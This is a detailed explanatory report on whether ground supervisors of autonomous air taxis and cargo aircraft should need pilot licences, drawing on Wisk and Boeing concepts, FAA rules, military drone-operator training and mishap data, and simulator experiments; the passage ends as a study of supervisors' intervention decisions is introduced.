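# Do remote supervisors of autonomous aircraft need to be licensed pilots?

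## What does a remote supervisor do, and what does a pilot licence certify?

A remote supervisor is a person on the ground who monitors aircraft that fly themselves and can send them commands, but does not steer them. The aircraft are uncrewed, meaning they have no pilot on board, though an air taxi may still carry passengers. Companies want remote supervisors for delivery drones, air taxis and large cargo aircraft, and regulators must decide what to require of the supervisors. To fly a crewed aircraft, a person needs a pilot licence (called a pilot certificate in the United States), which a state grants after training, tests and usually a medical check. Whether the same licence suits a remote supervisor depends first on what the job involves.

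### Wisk's multi-vehicle supervisor

Wisk Aero, a Californian subsidiary of Boeing, is developing an electric air taxi with four passenger seats and no pilot's seat. It calls the person on the ground a "multi-vehicle supervisor". Nobody does this job for paying passengers yet, so the job description is a plan from the companies that want approval for it. Ryan, in *Second Wisk Gen 6 Aircraft Begins Flight Testing*, reported in May 2026 that two aircraft were in flight test but had not yet made the transition from hovering to flight on the wing. In November Wisk opened a landing pad at Hollister, California, where, according to AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026), it will test navigation in low visibility and landings without GPS.

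In Wisk's *Creating a New Role in Aviation*, the supervisor works from an operations centre and handles several aircraft at once, starting each flight, monitoring it and talking to air traffic control. Other staff take on work that a captain would otherwise do or oversee. Wisk's *Putting the Human into Autonomous Flight with Human Oversight* assigns planning and dispatch to a fleet manager, passengers' comfort to a hospitality manager and boarding to a ground crew. In Boeing and Wisk's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2023), trained and certified ground staff also judge whether the aircraft is fit to fly, because the supervisor is not there to inspect it.

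The supervisor has few commands. They can send the aircraft to another landing site, change its route when a controller asks, or order an immediate precautionary landing, and the automation flies the manoeuvre. Boeing adds heading and altitude commands, on an interface like an airliner's autopilot panel, for when a controller wants the aircraft on a particular course. But the supervisor cannot bank the aircraft, raise its nose or hold it in a hover. Wisk's system has no stick or pedals, and its aircraft has no cockpit. Wisk's head of autonomy explained in Aerospace America's *Wisk shares details of its nearly autonomous concept of operations* that the cabin screens only inform passengers, who cannot intervene.

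Wisk justifies this as a division of labour. Software handles the tasks that recur constantly or allow no delay, such as adjusting the remaining rotors when one of the twelve fails, and the person handles the rare and complicated ones. Boeing assumes that the radio link can fail, so the aircraft must be able to complete its flight safely without any command from the ground, even in an emergency. Giving the supervisor a control stick would add little to such an aircraft, and it would not make a less capable one safe, because the stick would depend on the same link.

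Boeing's plan lets one supervisor oversee up to three aircraft at first, a ratio that Wisk considers essential to an affordable service, according to AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* (2026). Wisk and NASA have tested the ratio in a simulator, recording response times, workload and the supervisors' awareness of the situation. Air traffic controllers talked to Wisk's supervisors during routine flights and contingencies on routes between two airports in the San Francisco Bay Area. Wisk (2026) announced in July that the exercise showed the ratio was feasible, but the announcement contained no scores, and the company gave no date for repeating the work in flight.

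### One flight and one diversion

In Boeing's description of a typical trip, the fleet manager prepares a plan with the route, expected energy use, reserves and alternative landing sites, and air traffic control approves the flight plan. The supervisor reviews the whole package and may reject it. If the supervisor accepts it, they take legal responsibility for the flight, become the final authority on changes and upload the plan to the aircraft.

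When the ground crew report that the aircraft is ready, the supervisor arranges the tow to the pad, requests a clearance for the entire route and sends a signal that authorises takeoff. The aircraft takes off by itself within its time slot and cruises at 1,200 to 4,000 feet on a flight of half an hour or less. The supervisor monitors traffic, weather and battery and, if nothing goes wrong, has almost nothing to do. Before landing, the supervisor confirms with the controller and the vertiport (a small airfield for air taxis) that the landing slot is still free, and runs a last system check. The aircraft lands and switches off its motors. The supervisor's responsibility ends when he or she disconnects from the aircraft after the final report.

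If a broken-down aircraft is blocking the pad, the vertiport manager gives no landing instructions. In Boeing's scheme, the supervisor then chooses whether to put the arriving aircraft into a holding pattern, delay the arrival and try again, or divert to another vertiport. Batteries leave little room for waiting, and every minute in the hold uses energy that a later diversion may need. To divert, the supervisor agrees the change with air traffic control and sends the command, and the aircraft flies to the new site. Two other flights may need the supervisor's attention in the meantime, unless a colleague takes them over using the handover procedure Boeing foresees. This work requires fairly quick judgement but not manual flying skill.

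The aircraft diverts to an alternative site automatically if its projected energy becomes too low for the destination, and it makes last-moment manoeuvres to avoid a collision without waiting for approval. If the link drops, the aircraft transmits transponder code 7400 and continues along the route that controllers last cleared. The supervisor can then only alert the controllers by other means and check that the code is showing. Boeing keeps supervisors responsible through all phases of flight, so the supervisor is still responsible for the aircraft while unable to command it.

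### Steering, plotting and supervising

A remote pilot is a person on the ground who controls an uncrewed aircraft's flight and is legally responsible for it. Some remote pilots steer by hand, using a stick and video from an onboard camera. They correct the aircraft from second to second, as a pilot on board would, but they cannot feel its motion and the link adds a delay. Others enter waypoints, which are map positions that an autopilot flies to in order. They may act only every few minutes and can let the autopilot correct for gusts, but they still choose the path and manage the flight along it. A Wisk supervisor would instead accept a path that the fleet manager has planned and step in only when needed.

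Supervising is hard to separate from entering waypoints. A supervisor who sets a heading and an altitude at a controller's request is momentarily doing what a remote pilot with an autopilot does. Job titles do little to clarify the difference. Boeing states that the supervisor "will not function as a remote pilot", but its roadmap lists supervisors in the row headed "Pilot". AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* quotes a NASA overview that refers to "one pilot" who might manage several aircraft remotely. The planned job resembles a pilot's in legal responsibility but not in manual work.

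### What a pilot licence certifies

A private licence lets its holder fly for personal purposes, and a commercial licence lets the holder fly for pay. Each certifies several kinds of knowledge and skill. Applicants pass a knowledge test on subjects such as rules, weather and navigation, and then a flight test, in which an examiner assesses how they handle the aircraft and make decisions.

eCFR's *§ 61.107 Flight proficiency*, part of the US government's online edition of its regulations, lists twelve areas of training for a private licence on single-engine aeroplanes. Five are exercises in handling the aircraft: takeoffs, landings and go-arounds; performance manoeuvres; manoeuvres by reference to the ground; slow flight and stalls; and basic manoeuvres on instruments. A Wisk supervisor would have no controls for performing any of these. The other seven include preflight preparation, navigation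 and emergency operations, which have some counterpart in the supervisor's work. The list for powered-lift aircraft, which rise vertically and then fly on wings, adds hovering.

In addition to the tests, eCFR's *§ 61.109 Aeronautical experience* requires at least 40 flight hours for a private licence, for both aeroplanes and powered-lift aircraft. Of these, 20 must be instruction and 10 solo, including a solo trip of 150 nautical miles with landings at three places. Three hours must be training in flying by instruments alone. Applicants can normally count only 2.5 hours in a simulator, or 5 in a course at a certified training centre. An approved course at such a centre also lowers the total to 35 hours. Most of the hours must therefore be flown in an aircraft, in conditions quite unlike those at a supervisor's desk.

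The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule *§ 61.129 Aeronautical experience* (2025) requires at least 250 hours for a commercial licence on single-engine aeroplanes. These must include 100 hours as pilot in command and ten of instrument training, according to a reprint of the rule, Angle of Attack's *Aeronautical Experience*. The student guide *Commercial Pilot Requirements* explains that flying in cloud requires a further qualification, the instrument rating, and that a commercial pilot without one works under restrictions. Wisk intends to operate under instrument flight rules, with published routes and clearances from controllers, so a pilot on board would need the rating for the same trip. The procedural half of the rating is probably the part of a pilot's training closest to the supervisor's work.

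A pilot who flies for pay must also hold at least a second-class medical certificate, the middle of three US grades. Wisk argues that its new supervisor role could be open to people whom medical rules bar from airliner cockpits, such as wheelchair users. The argument is reasonable for impairments of limbs that the job does not use, but weaker for poor eyesight or a risk of sudden collapse, since a supervisor who loses consciousness may leave three flights unwatched.

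Besides recording a pilot's skill, the licence gives the state a means of discipline. The pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has the final say over its operation, and the state can suspend or revoke the licence of a pilot who breaks the rules.

### Three possible requirements

A regulator could require supervisors to hold a full pilot licence, which would guarantee that they have training and experience in flying crewed aircraft.

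A regulator could instead require only a remote pilot licence, a separate permission to operate uncrewed aircraft that need not involve any cockpit experience. Crassidis points out in *Drone Use Is About to Soar as FAA Scraps Line-of-Sight Rule* that commercial drone operators in the United States already need one, called the remote pilot certificate. Newcomers must pass a knowledge test to earn it, but there is no minimum number of flight hours.

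A regulator could instead leave training to the employer, require no personal licence and inspect the company rather than the individual. The FAA took this approach in Part 108, the rule it proposed in August 2025 for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight, where the aircraft is too far away for the operator to see. Under that rule, "flight coordinators" would watch individual flights. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

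People who argue about licensing often confuse the question of whether supervisors need time in a cockpit, which is about skill, with the question of whether they need a licence of any kind, which is more about who tests them and who can bar them from the work. A state could create a demanding supervisor's licence, with an examination and a medical check, without requiring any flying hours. A licence also doesn't replace employer training. Airline pilots have both, and Boeing assumes that air-taxi operators will hold the same kinds of company certificate as airlines and charter firms. Wisk has tried its supervisor's station with pilots and non-pilots, but in a March 2026 press release it still counted pilot certification among the regulatory gaps.

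### The parts of airmanship

People who want remote supervisors to be pilots usually want airmanship as well as the licence. Airmanship is the knowledge, skill, judgement and discipline a pilot uses to keep a flight safe. It has roughly four parts, some of which would be more useful to a supervisor than others.

| Part of airmanship | Supervisor's matching task | Could it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
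| Hand-flying | None; automation keeps the aircraft stable | Not directly |
| Knowledge of weather and airspace | Reviewing or rejecting the plan; talking to controllers | Yes, though a classroom can teach much of it |
| Decision-making | Choosing to hold, delay, divert or land at once | Probably, but with several aircraft and no bodily cues |
| Discipline | Completing checks, staying alert, handing over cleanly | Possibly; quiet monitoring differs from active flying |

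The parts may overlap more than the table shows. A pilot who has felt an aircraft sink in a downdraught may read a wind report differently from someone who has only studied the subject, and hand-flying would then have improved the pilot's judgement. Experiments are needed to show whether the improvement is large enough to matter.

### Complacency, automation bias and transfer

Supervisors are complacent when they check automation less often than its actual reliability warrants, and so notice failures late or miss them. Occasional checks may be enough for a very reliable system. Boeing acknowledges that "people are poor at simple monitoring functions" and wants software to raise an alert when a flight deviates from its plan.

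Automation bias means following an automated recommendation, or failing to act because the system gave none, when other available information shows that this is wrong. For example, a supervisor might accept the computer's suggested landing site although the weather display shows a storm over it, or do nothing about a falling battery reading because no alert has sounded.

Transfer is the effect of skill learned in one task on performance in another. It is positive when the earlier skill helps. For example, a pilot who already knows how controllers phrase instructions will follow them sooner at a supervisor's station. Transfer is negative when the earlier skill hinders, as when a pilot waits for a change in engine noise or a lurch in the seat, which a supervisor on the ground can't hear or feel. Judged on skill alone, a pilot licence is worth requiring only if 40 or 250 hours of flying make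 a better supervisor than the same time spent training at the supervisor's station.

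## What happened when armed forces let non-pilots operate uncrewed aircraft?

The US Army, Navy and Marine Corps trained enlisted personnel to operate uncrewed aircraft and did not require cockpit experience, while the Air Force required pilots. Most of these operators were remote pilots rather than remote supervisors, because they could steer with a stick for at least part of the flight. Their record is still relevant to licensing, and people have cited it to argue both that operators need cockpit experience and that it makes them worse at the job.

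### Who could operate what in 2000

In *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Operator Qualifications*, a report for the Air Force Research Laboratory, Weeks (2000) compared the services' entry rules for operators of uncrewed aircraft. The Air Force was then 855 pilots short and expected the gap to reach 2,000 by 2002, so critics asked why it was using pilots on aircraft without cockpits. Weeks interviewed experts in the services, government and industry and read the regulations, but did not measure how well anyone flew.

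The Navy and Marine Corps operated a small reconnaissance aircraft called the Pioneer, and the Army operated a larger one called the Hunter. Both aircraft needed two kinds of operator. An external pilot stood near the landing site and flew takeoffs and landings by eye, using a controller like a model aeroplane's. An internal pilot sat in a ground station and handled the rest of the flight, mostly by monitoring the autopilot. Marines could enter internal-pilot training straight from basic training and finish it in eight weeks. The Army's course took 23 weeks and required a minimum aptitude score. External pilots, whose flying was harder, took courses of 16 to 24 weeks.

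One person controlled the Air Force's Predator from takeoff to landing, using a joystick, throttle and rudder pedals. That person had to be a fixed-wing pilot, or a navigator who also held an FAA commercial licence with an instrument rating. Before starting the nine-week Predator course, a pilot had completed about a year of military flight training and further training on a crewed aircraft, such as a fighter or transport. The Air Force also accepted pilots whom its doctors had grounded, if they obtained a waiver, so it evidently valued a flying background more than current fitness to fly.

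The Navy and Marine Corps did require one member of a Pioneer crew, the mission commander, to be an aviation officer. The commander had overall responsibility for the flight. Marine officers told Weeks that the commander needed to understand the risks of operating near crewed aircraft, and that aviators planned missions better and had more influence with the people who requested them. The Army gave the same job to sergeants, and Weeks accepted that they had done it successfully. A Wisk supervisor would have legal responsibility for a flight but very little control over its path, so the job may be closer to the mission commander's than to the internal pilot's.

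Two other aircraft in the study had no control stick. The British Army's Phoenix followed a programmed route, and its controller could intervene only by choosing an altitude, speed, heading or preset manoeuvre from an on-screen menu. The controller was typically a corporal with three weeks' training, and the army required no flight medical. The American Global Hawk, still in development, had a similar menu, with commands such as "return to base" and "change heading". Its test controllers nevertheless recommended that trainees be instrument-rated pilots with more than 500 flight hours and then spend 200 to 250 hours in a simulator.

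The Global Hawk controllers told Weeks that they had to imagine themselves in the aircraft to notice when something was wrong, and that flying had helped them learn to do this. They may well have been right, but they were describing their own experience, and nobody without flying experience had tried the job. The aircraft also differed greatly in capability: the Phoenix flew up to about 8,000 feet high and 38 nautical miles from its controller, while the Global Hawk was designed to fly above 50,000 feet and cross oceans.

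### Airspace rules and service policy

Weeks concluded that the entry rules differed because of where the aircraft flew and what each service had decided, not because anyone had shown that pilots did the job better. In March 1999 the FAA issued a notice that treated the military's remotely operated aircraft as aircraft when they left restricted airspace, which is set apart for activities such as military training. From then on, the qualifications an operator needed depended on the airspace. The Pioneer and Hunter flew no higher than 15,000 feet and could stay in restricted areas, where their operators needed no instrument rating. The Predator could reach 25,000 feet and fly 400 nautical miles from its operator. To use that range it had to fly under instrument rules, so its operator needed an instrument rating, which only pilots of crewed aircraft could hold.

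The notice better explains why the Air Force kept its requirement than why it adopted it, because the Predator syllabus containing the requirement dates from February 1998, 13 months before the notice. Weeks found that the case for the requirement had until then rested on the views of Predator operators, who told the researchers Hall and Tirre in 1998 that cockpit experience was essential. Air Force policy required all of these operators to be rated aviators, so none had learned the job without that experience. Weeks expected that pointing to policy "will not end the controversy", and he called for research into the skills operators actually used. The Air Force laboratory in Mesa, Arizona, had already begun such work, which led to experiments with pilots and non-pilots on a Predator simulator.

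The Navy, meanwhile, had lost Pioneers to human error. It responded by working on aptitude tests and medical standards for operators rather than requiring a pilot licence, as Biggerstaff, Blower and colleagues describe in *The Development and Initial Validation of the Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) External Pilot Selection System*. They traced the trouble to external pilots, who must mentally reverse left and right when the aircraft flies towards them. For internal pilots, who worked largely through the autopilot, they found no critical skill that seemed worth screening for. Scores on their computer tests accounted for about 86 percent of the variation in external pilots' performance (adjusted R² = 0.86). But they had tested only eight students and six qualified operators, and a model fitted to so few people usually appears more accurate than it is.

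### The Air Force trains officers who had never flown

The Air Force changed its policy when it ran short of pilots. Demand for Predators in Iraq and Afghanistan was growing quickly, and the service wanted to go from about 450 operators to 1,100 by 2012, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *UAV Pilots* (2009). In September 2008 its chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, announced that about 100 new graduates of military pilot training would go to uncrewed aircraft each year without first serving on a crewed type. The Air Force would also try to train officers who were not pilots.

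The Air Force's first trial class began in January 2009 with ten officers from various fields. Brigadier General Lyn Sherlock, who directed air operations on the Air Staff, did not want them to hold even a private licence, because the Air Force wanted to see how far it could teach the skills from scratch. The trainees were carefully chosen, however. More than 700 people had enquired about the programme, and the Air Force screened candidates for motor skills, vision and decision-making under stress.

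The Air Force still gave non-pilots some time in a cockpit before they operated uncrewed aircraft. *Putting the Pilot in the RPAs* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2010) describes the course for remotely piloted aircraft (RPAs), which began in Pueblo, Colorado, with just over 18 hours of instruction in light aircraft. Students then moved to Texas for ten weeks of instrument training, including 36 missions in a simulator of the T-6 training aeroplane, and a month on sensors, weapons and mission planning. They learned to operate the Predator or the larger Reaper only after completing this training.

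After two classes, the Air Force decided to add two weeks to the flying stage and raise cockpit time from 18 hours to 37. Lieutenant Colonel Bryan Runkle, who directed development of the course, hoped the extra flying would make students more aware of what was happening around the aircraft. He called the feedback "mixed" because some students did very well and others had difficulty, though all were getting through. General Stephen Lorenz, who headed Air Force training, reported no glaring deficiencies. The Air Force Research Laboratory was following the graduates to compare them with conventionally trained pilots, but the course had run only five classes of about ten students, which was too few to judge the results.

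The Air Force made the separate course permanent in June 2010. Graduates received their own wings and an aeronautical rating as remote pilots, and committed to six years of service on uncrewed aircraft. The Air Force's system resembled a civilian remote pilot licence with some compulsory cockpit time. The Army's was closer to training by an employer, although an army can test and discipline its operators in ways that a delivery company cannot.

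The U.S. Air Force began training enlisted airmen as remote pilots in 2016, to operate the Global Hawk. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Enlisted Airmen Begin RPA Pilot Training*, Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James linked their admission to commanders' continual demand for these aircraft. The Air Force changed the rank requirement but kept the flying stage of the course. It announced that two master sergeants had flown solo in a DA-20 light aircraft during initial training, the first enlisted airmen to fly solo in six decades. According to the Air Force, one of the first three enlisted graduates was a distinguished graduate of his class, although almost 90 percent of the class were recent college graduates.

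| Route | Flying in a crewed aircraft beforehand |
|---|---|
| Enlisted Hunter, Pioneer and Phoenix operators, 2000 | None required |
| Air Force pilots reassigned to the Predator | About a year of pilot training, then a crewed military aircraft |
| Pilot-training graduates sent directly, from 2008 | About a year of pilot training |
| First two trial classes of non-pilots | Just over 18 hours |
| Later non-pilot classes | 37 hours planned |
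| Enlisted Global Hawk pilots, from 2016 | Initial flight training, including solo flight |

The Air Force set out to train people without a private licence, but ended up giving them nearly as many flying hours as the 40 the FAA normally requires for one. That suggests its instructors saw value in flying. But the trial had no group without cockpit time, and the Air Force decided to add the hours before it had any measured comparison of graduates.

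The U.S. Air Force has also kept adjusting the course. DeKunder, in *RPA student pilots gain experience in T-6A orientation flight*, describes an attempt to give students rides in a real T-6, though storms kept 11 of the first 12 on the ground. In another revision, the Air Force moved multitasking practice earlier in the course and let sensor operators join the simulator sessions. The 37-hour figure is from 2010 and should not be taken as the Air Force's requirement in 2025 or 2026.

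### Did aircraft operated by pilots have more mishaps?

While the Air Force was adding cockpit hours, critics pointed to its accidents. In 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's departing head of acquisition, criticized the Air Force for having pilots land Predators by hand while the Army let software land its aircraft. The Register (2009) presented this as a contrast between fully qualified pilots and the Army's cheaply trained operators, but warned that news outlets had reported Young's figures differently and that his staff had issued corrections.

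Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009) gives Pentagon figures from March of that year. The Air Force had lost 65 of the 195 Predators it had bought since 1994 in serious accidents. Investigators blamed human error for 36 percent of the losses, and 15 percent of the accidents happened during landing. If the 15 percent applies to the 65 lost aircraft, a perfect automatic landing system could have saved about ten of them. Air & Space Forces Magazine responded that no such system was available for the Predator, and that signal delay had been a leading contributor to landing mishaps when operators in the United States landed aircraft overseas. That delay would have hampered operators whether or not they were pilots.

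Navy researchers Pagan, Astwood and Phillips (2014) wrote in *Operator Qualification Differences between Manned and Unmanned Aerial System (UAS)* that uncrewed aircraft operated by military pilots had "significantly more human factors related mishaps" than those operated by enlisted personnel. These are mishaps in which the crew's actions, or the design of their displays and procedures, played a part. The researchers suggested negative transfer as a possible cause, meaning that habits learned in the cockpit may interfere with operating an uncrewed aircraft.

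The mishap claim comes from the paper's introduction. The study itself compared lists of the skills and traits that Navy experts had rated important for uncrewed and crewed flying. Of the 42 on the uncrewed list, 38 were also on the list for student pilots. The student pilots' list also included items, such as hand-eye coordination, depth perception and spatial orientation, that the experts had not rated as important for uncrewed aircraft. The overlap gives little reason to think that pilots are unsuited to the work. It also doesn't show that operators need to fly, because an employer could select for many of the shared items, such as dependability and oral comprehension, without requiring anyone to fly.

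For the mishaps, Pagan and her co-authors cite *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, Williams's 2004 study for the FAA. Williams sorted military accidents by cause from brief official summaries, using his own judgement where necessary. He did not test the effect of the operators' backgrounds.

| Aircraft | Operators | Usual landing method | Accidents | Involving human factors |
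|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | Air Force pilots | By hand, through a camera | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Hunter | Army enlisted | By hand, by eye | 32 | 15 (47%) |
| Pioneer | Navy and Marine enlisted | By hand, by eye | 239 | 68 (28%) |
| Shadow | Army enlisted | Automatic | 24 | 5 (21%) |

Pagan and her colleagues compared the Predator with the Shadow, the two extremes in this table. The difference between 8 of 12 and 5 of 24 is unlikely to be chance. But the percentages are shares of accidents and don't measure how often the aircraft crashed. Williams would have needed to divide the accidents by hours flown to measure that. A fleet with poor engines will have a low share of human-factors accidents even if its operators are careless, because engine failures cause so many of its crashes.

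The share of mishaps attributed to human error can also change while the operators' background stays much the same. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported an analysis by the psychologist Robert Nullmeyer, who found that equipment was the main factor in Predator mishaps from 1997 to 2006, but human error accounted for 83 percent of more recent ones. The Air Force had drawn its operators from rated aviators for about a decade and had only just begun to train others.

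Enlisted personnel operated both of the Army's aircraft, so comparing the two is a useful check. The share of accidents involving human factors was 26 percentage points higher for the Hunter than for the Shadow, a bigger gap than the 20 points between the Hunter and the pilot-operated Predator. Landing is an obvious reason for the Hunter's higher share. Errors by external pilots during landing figured in seven of its 15 human-factors accidents. The Shadow had an automatic landing system instead of an external pilot, and that system failed in six accidents, which Williams counted separately from human factors.

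The samples also differed in severity. For the Air Force, Williams could obtain only Class A mishaps, the most serious grade, which generally involved at least a million dollars' damage, a death or a permanent total disability. Rash, LeDuc and Manning (2006), in *Human Factors in U.S. Military Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Accidents*, explain that reviewers had started to include the Army's minor Class D accidents because some of its aircraft cost less than the Class A threshold. A Shadow, for example, cost about $325,000. Williams therefore compared the Predator's most serious accidents with a broader range of Army accidents.

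Williams thought the control stations differed too much to analyze together. On the Predator, for example, the key sequence that controlled the lights was almost the same as the one that shut off the engine, so an experienced pilot or a newly trained non-pilot could enter the wrong one.

### How the gap could arise with identical operators

In this invented example, pilots operate fleet A, enlisted personnel operate fleet B, and each fleet makes 10,000 flights. The two groups are equally skilled. In both, one in 1,000 manual landings ends in a crash, and one in 2,500 handovers of control between crews causes a crash.

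Fleet A's operators land the aircraft by hand and fly long missions with two handovers each. Fleet B's aircraft land automatically and fly shorter missions with one handover. Fleet B also has a cheaper airframe that breaks down more often, and its landing system sometimes fails.

| Cause of accident | Fleet A (pilots) | Fleet B (enlisted) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator error in landing | 10 | 0 |
| Error in a handover | 8 | 4 |
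| Airframe or engine failure | 9 | 12 |
| Failure of automatic landing | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 27 | 20 |
| Share due to operators | 67% | 20% |

The gap in the bottom row comes from differences in landing systems, handovers and airframes, not from pilots being worse at the job. If the two groups of operators changed places, every number in the table would stay the same. If fleet A had fleet B's landing system, with the same four failures, its share would fall to 38 percent (8 of 21). If it also had one handover per flight instead of two, its share would fall further, to 24 percent (4 of 17). The difference in airframes accounts for the rest of the gap. Dividing by the number of flights, which Williams's figures do not allow, would not fix the comparison, because fleet A would still have 18 operator-caused accidents to fleet B's four.

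Operators' backgrounds could still have an effect, in either direction, that the real figures don't show. A researcher would have to compare people with different backgrounds doing the same work on the same aircraft to find it.

### Two kinds of student on the same aircraft

The Air Force's 11th Reconnaissance Squadron trained Predator crews at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. After 2009, its students included both graduates of conventional pilot training and people from the new remote-pilot course. Shephard Media's *AUVSI 2014* (2014) reported on a comparison of Predator and Reaper students from the two routes, which the squadron was presenting at an industry conference that week. Students from the remote-pilot course had needed more check rides, which are flight tests with an examiner, than those from pilot training. Major Jack Antedomenico, from Creech, concluded that a private pilot licence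 "is a necessary foundation for an RPA [remotely piloted aircraft] pilot".

This is better evidence about background than the mishap figures because it comes much closer to holding the aircraft constant. Extra check rides presumably mean that more students failed on their first attempt, which matters to anyone running a school. But the full results do not seem to be public, and without the number of students and the size of the difference, readers cannot tell whether the effect is large or small.

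The groups differed in more than flying experience. Conventional pilot training lasted about a year, roughly twice as long as the remote-pilot course in 2010, so its graduates had spent longer flying and longer studying weather, procedures and emergencies. The Air Force had also selected the two groups separately. When the first three pilot-training graduates sent directly to the Predator completed their course, Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted Major Richard Kattau, an instructor from the same squadron, as saying that their biggest strength was their ability and willingness to learn.

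The comparison does not fully support Antedomenico's conclusion about the private licence. The remote-pilot students needed more check rides, but if they had flown the planned 37 hours, they already had nearly the minimum for a private licence. They may have needed more flying hours, the licence's examinations, or some other kind of training. To show that a private licence is necessary, the squadron would have had to include students who had never flown. The squadron was also teaching people to operate an aircraft with a stick and pedals, so the pilots' advantage may have come partly from handling skills that a supervisor would not use.

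A smaller programme at Beale Air Force Base in California came closer to isolating the effect of cockpit time, and its students were training on the Global Hawk, which has no stick. In *Innovative 1st RS training provides RQ-4 student pilots valuable flying experience*, Viglianco describes how the base began in 2018 to offer these students extra flights in a Cessna 172, a four-seat light aeroplane. One student made five flights. After two classes, an instructor who helped start the programme reported better marks for airmanship and fewer downgrades on check rides, but acknowledged that the sample was small. The students had also volunteered and travelled to the airport in their own time, so they may have been keener than their classmates.

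Most of what the students said they had learned was about radio calls and local airspace. One explained that a Global Hawk pilot cannot see other aircraft, so listening to the radio is very important. An air-taxi supervisor would depend on the radio in much the same way. The Beale programme had no comparison group that practised on the ground with recorded or live radio traffic, so it could not show whether the students had needed to train in the Cessna.

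## Do pilots outperform non-pilots in controlled experiments?

In military records, the effect of operators' backgrounds is mixed up with differences in aircraft, missions and training. An experiment can remove most of those differences by giving pilots and non-pilots the same task on the same simulator. Researchers have run only a handful of such comparisons. In the earlier ones, people flew the aircraft by hand, and in later ones they mostly watched it fly itself. Pilots tended to do somewhat better than people with no relevant experience, and about as well as people who play a lot of video games. But the groups were so small that the researchers could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

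### Flying a simulated Predator by hand

Schreiber and colleagues (2002), at the Air Force Research Laboratory, studied how earlier flying experience affects how well people learn to fly a simulated Predator. Aviation Today's *Learning from UAV Mishaps* (2005) reports the laboratory's finding that 150 to 200 flight hours were enough for most pilots to learn the stick-and-rudder skills for basic manoeuvres and landings. Experienced pilots did not significantly outperform less experienced ones on basic simulated tasks.

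That range falls between the FAA's usual minimums of 40 hours for a private licence and 250 for a commercial one. If Predator operators need that many hours, a private licence involves too little hand-flying. But that many hours may be sufficient without being necessary, because a beginner might learn the same manoeuvres on the simulator, and the Air Force later trained non-pilots who had only 18 hours in light aircraft. A tie between experienced and less experienced pilots also doesn't show how either group compares with people who have never flown, because the first 50 hours in a cockpit could matter a good deal even if an extra hour adds nothing after a thousand.

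A Wisk supervisor has no stick, so stick-and-rudder skill has little direct bearing on the job. Judgement is more relevant. Aviation Today also mentions an Air Force finding that experienced military pilots made as many errors of judgement as enlisted operators without military flight training. The equal error counts are hard to interpret unless both groups faced the same number of decisions of the same difficulty.

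McKinley, McIntire and Funke (2011) looked for people other than pilots who might operate military uncrewed aircraft. *Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2026), a review from UNSW Canberra, says their 30 participants were divided equally among experienced pilots, experienced video game players and a control group. The tasks included landing a simulated Predator and playing a war game that required quick responses to many incoming threats.

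*Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators' accuracy and confidence of decisions* (Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier experiment by other researchers that compared pilots, gamers and a control group. The pilots and gamers both controlled and landed the aircraft better than the control group, but the pilots landed it no better than the gamers. In a war game, the gamers beat both other groups. Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues later ran their own comparison.

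The landing result suggests that flying experience helps with hand control, but that people can gain much the same skill from video games. The war game is more relevant to supervision because the player has to watch several things at once and decide which to deal with first. Pilots did no better than gamers at this. However, the game required constant quick reactions, while an air-taxi supervisor may have nothing to do for most of a flight and then have to notice that something has changed.

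For *The Effects of Commercial Video Game Playing*, Triplett (2008) interviewed nine people, including pilots of crewed aircraft, Predator pilots and frequent gamers, about the skills they used, to explain why gamers might do well. Pilots did not use some of their skills on the Predator, such as feeling a change in the aircraft's performance and judging a landing with their peripheral vision. Gamers had never had those cues and did not miss them. Triplett concluded that gamers could readily acquire new skills, including many related to operating the Predator, but he did not test anyone's performance. His interviews help explain McKinley's results, but nine people's accounts of their own abilities are weak evidence that gamers would make good operators.

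### Working as a two-person crew

Cuevas, Kendrick and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating UAS Operator Characteristics Influencing Mission Success*, gave students a task that combined operating the aircraft with planning and teamwork. Eighteen men on a university course in unmanned aircraft systems (UAS) worked in pairs, one as the pilot and the other as the sensor operator, who runs the cameras. Each pair took a simulated aircraft to a harbour, identified a vessel and brought the aircraft back, dealing along the way with an emergency such as an oil leak or an engine failure. Observers scored them against a checklist of behaviours. The researchers dropped one pair because of missing data, leaving eight crews.

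Students who had flown crewed aircraft scored higher in one category, crew resource management, which includes delegating tasks, asking for clarification and settling disagreements. The correlation between flight hours and these scores was 0.54, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Cuevas and her colleagues reported no significant correlation between flying experience and spatial orientation, problem solving or task management.

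A supervisor who has to coordinate with controllers, a fleet manager and ground crew would need crew resource management skills. Cuevas and her colleagues had expected pilots to be better at this because flight instruction includes training in it, but an employer could provide the same training without an aeroplane.

Even this one advantage is uncertain. The students answered more than a dozen background questions, and the researchers published scores for six categories of behaviour. If the researchers correlated only 12 of the answers with the six scores, they would have run 72 tests, and chance alone would produce three or four of the eight significant results they reported. They also used a one-tailed test, which makes it easier for a result in the predicted direction to count as significant. They treated the 16 students as separate cases, although two people in the same crew affect each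 other's scores.

One of the eight correlations was the opposite of what the researchers predicted. Students who had spent more hours practising on the simulator outside class scored lower on task management (a correlation of -0.51). Cuevas and her colleagues suggested that practice without an instructor's feedback had not helped. With so few students, the result may be due to chance, but it illustrates why hours at a supervisor's station, like hours in a cockpit, would not guarantee good training.

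### Leaving the automation alone or stepping in

Wheatcroft and colleagues came closest to testing a remote supervisor's decisions. Their 60 participants supervised a simulated cargo flight from Liverpool to Blackpool. The group included 15 professional pilots (airline pilots, military pilots or flying instructors), 15 private pilots, 15 gamers and 15 people who neither flew nor gamed.

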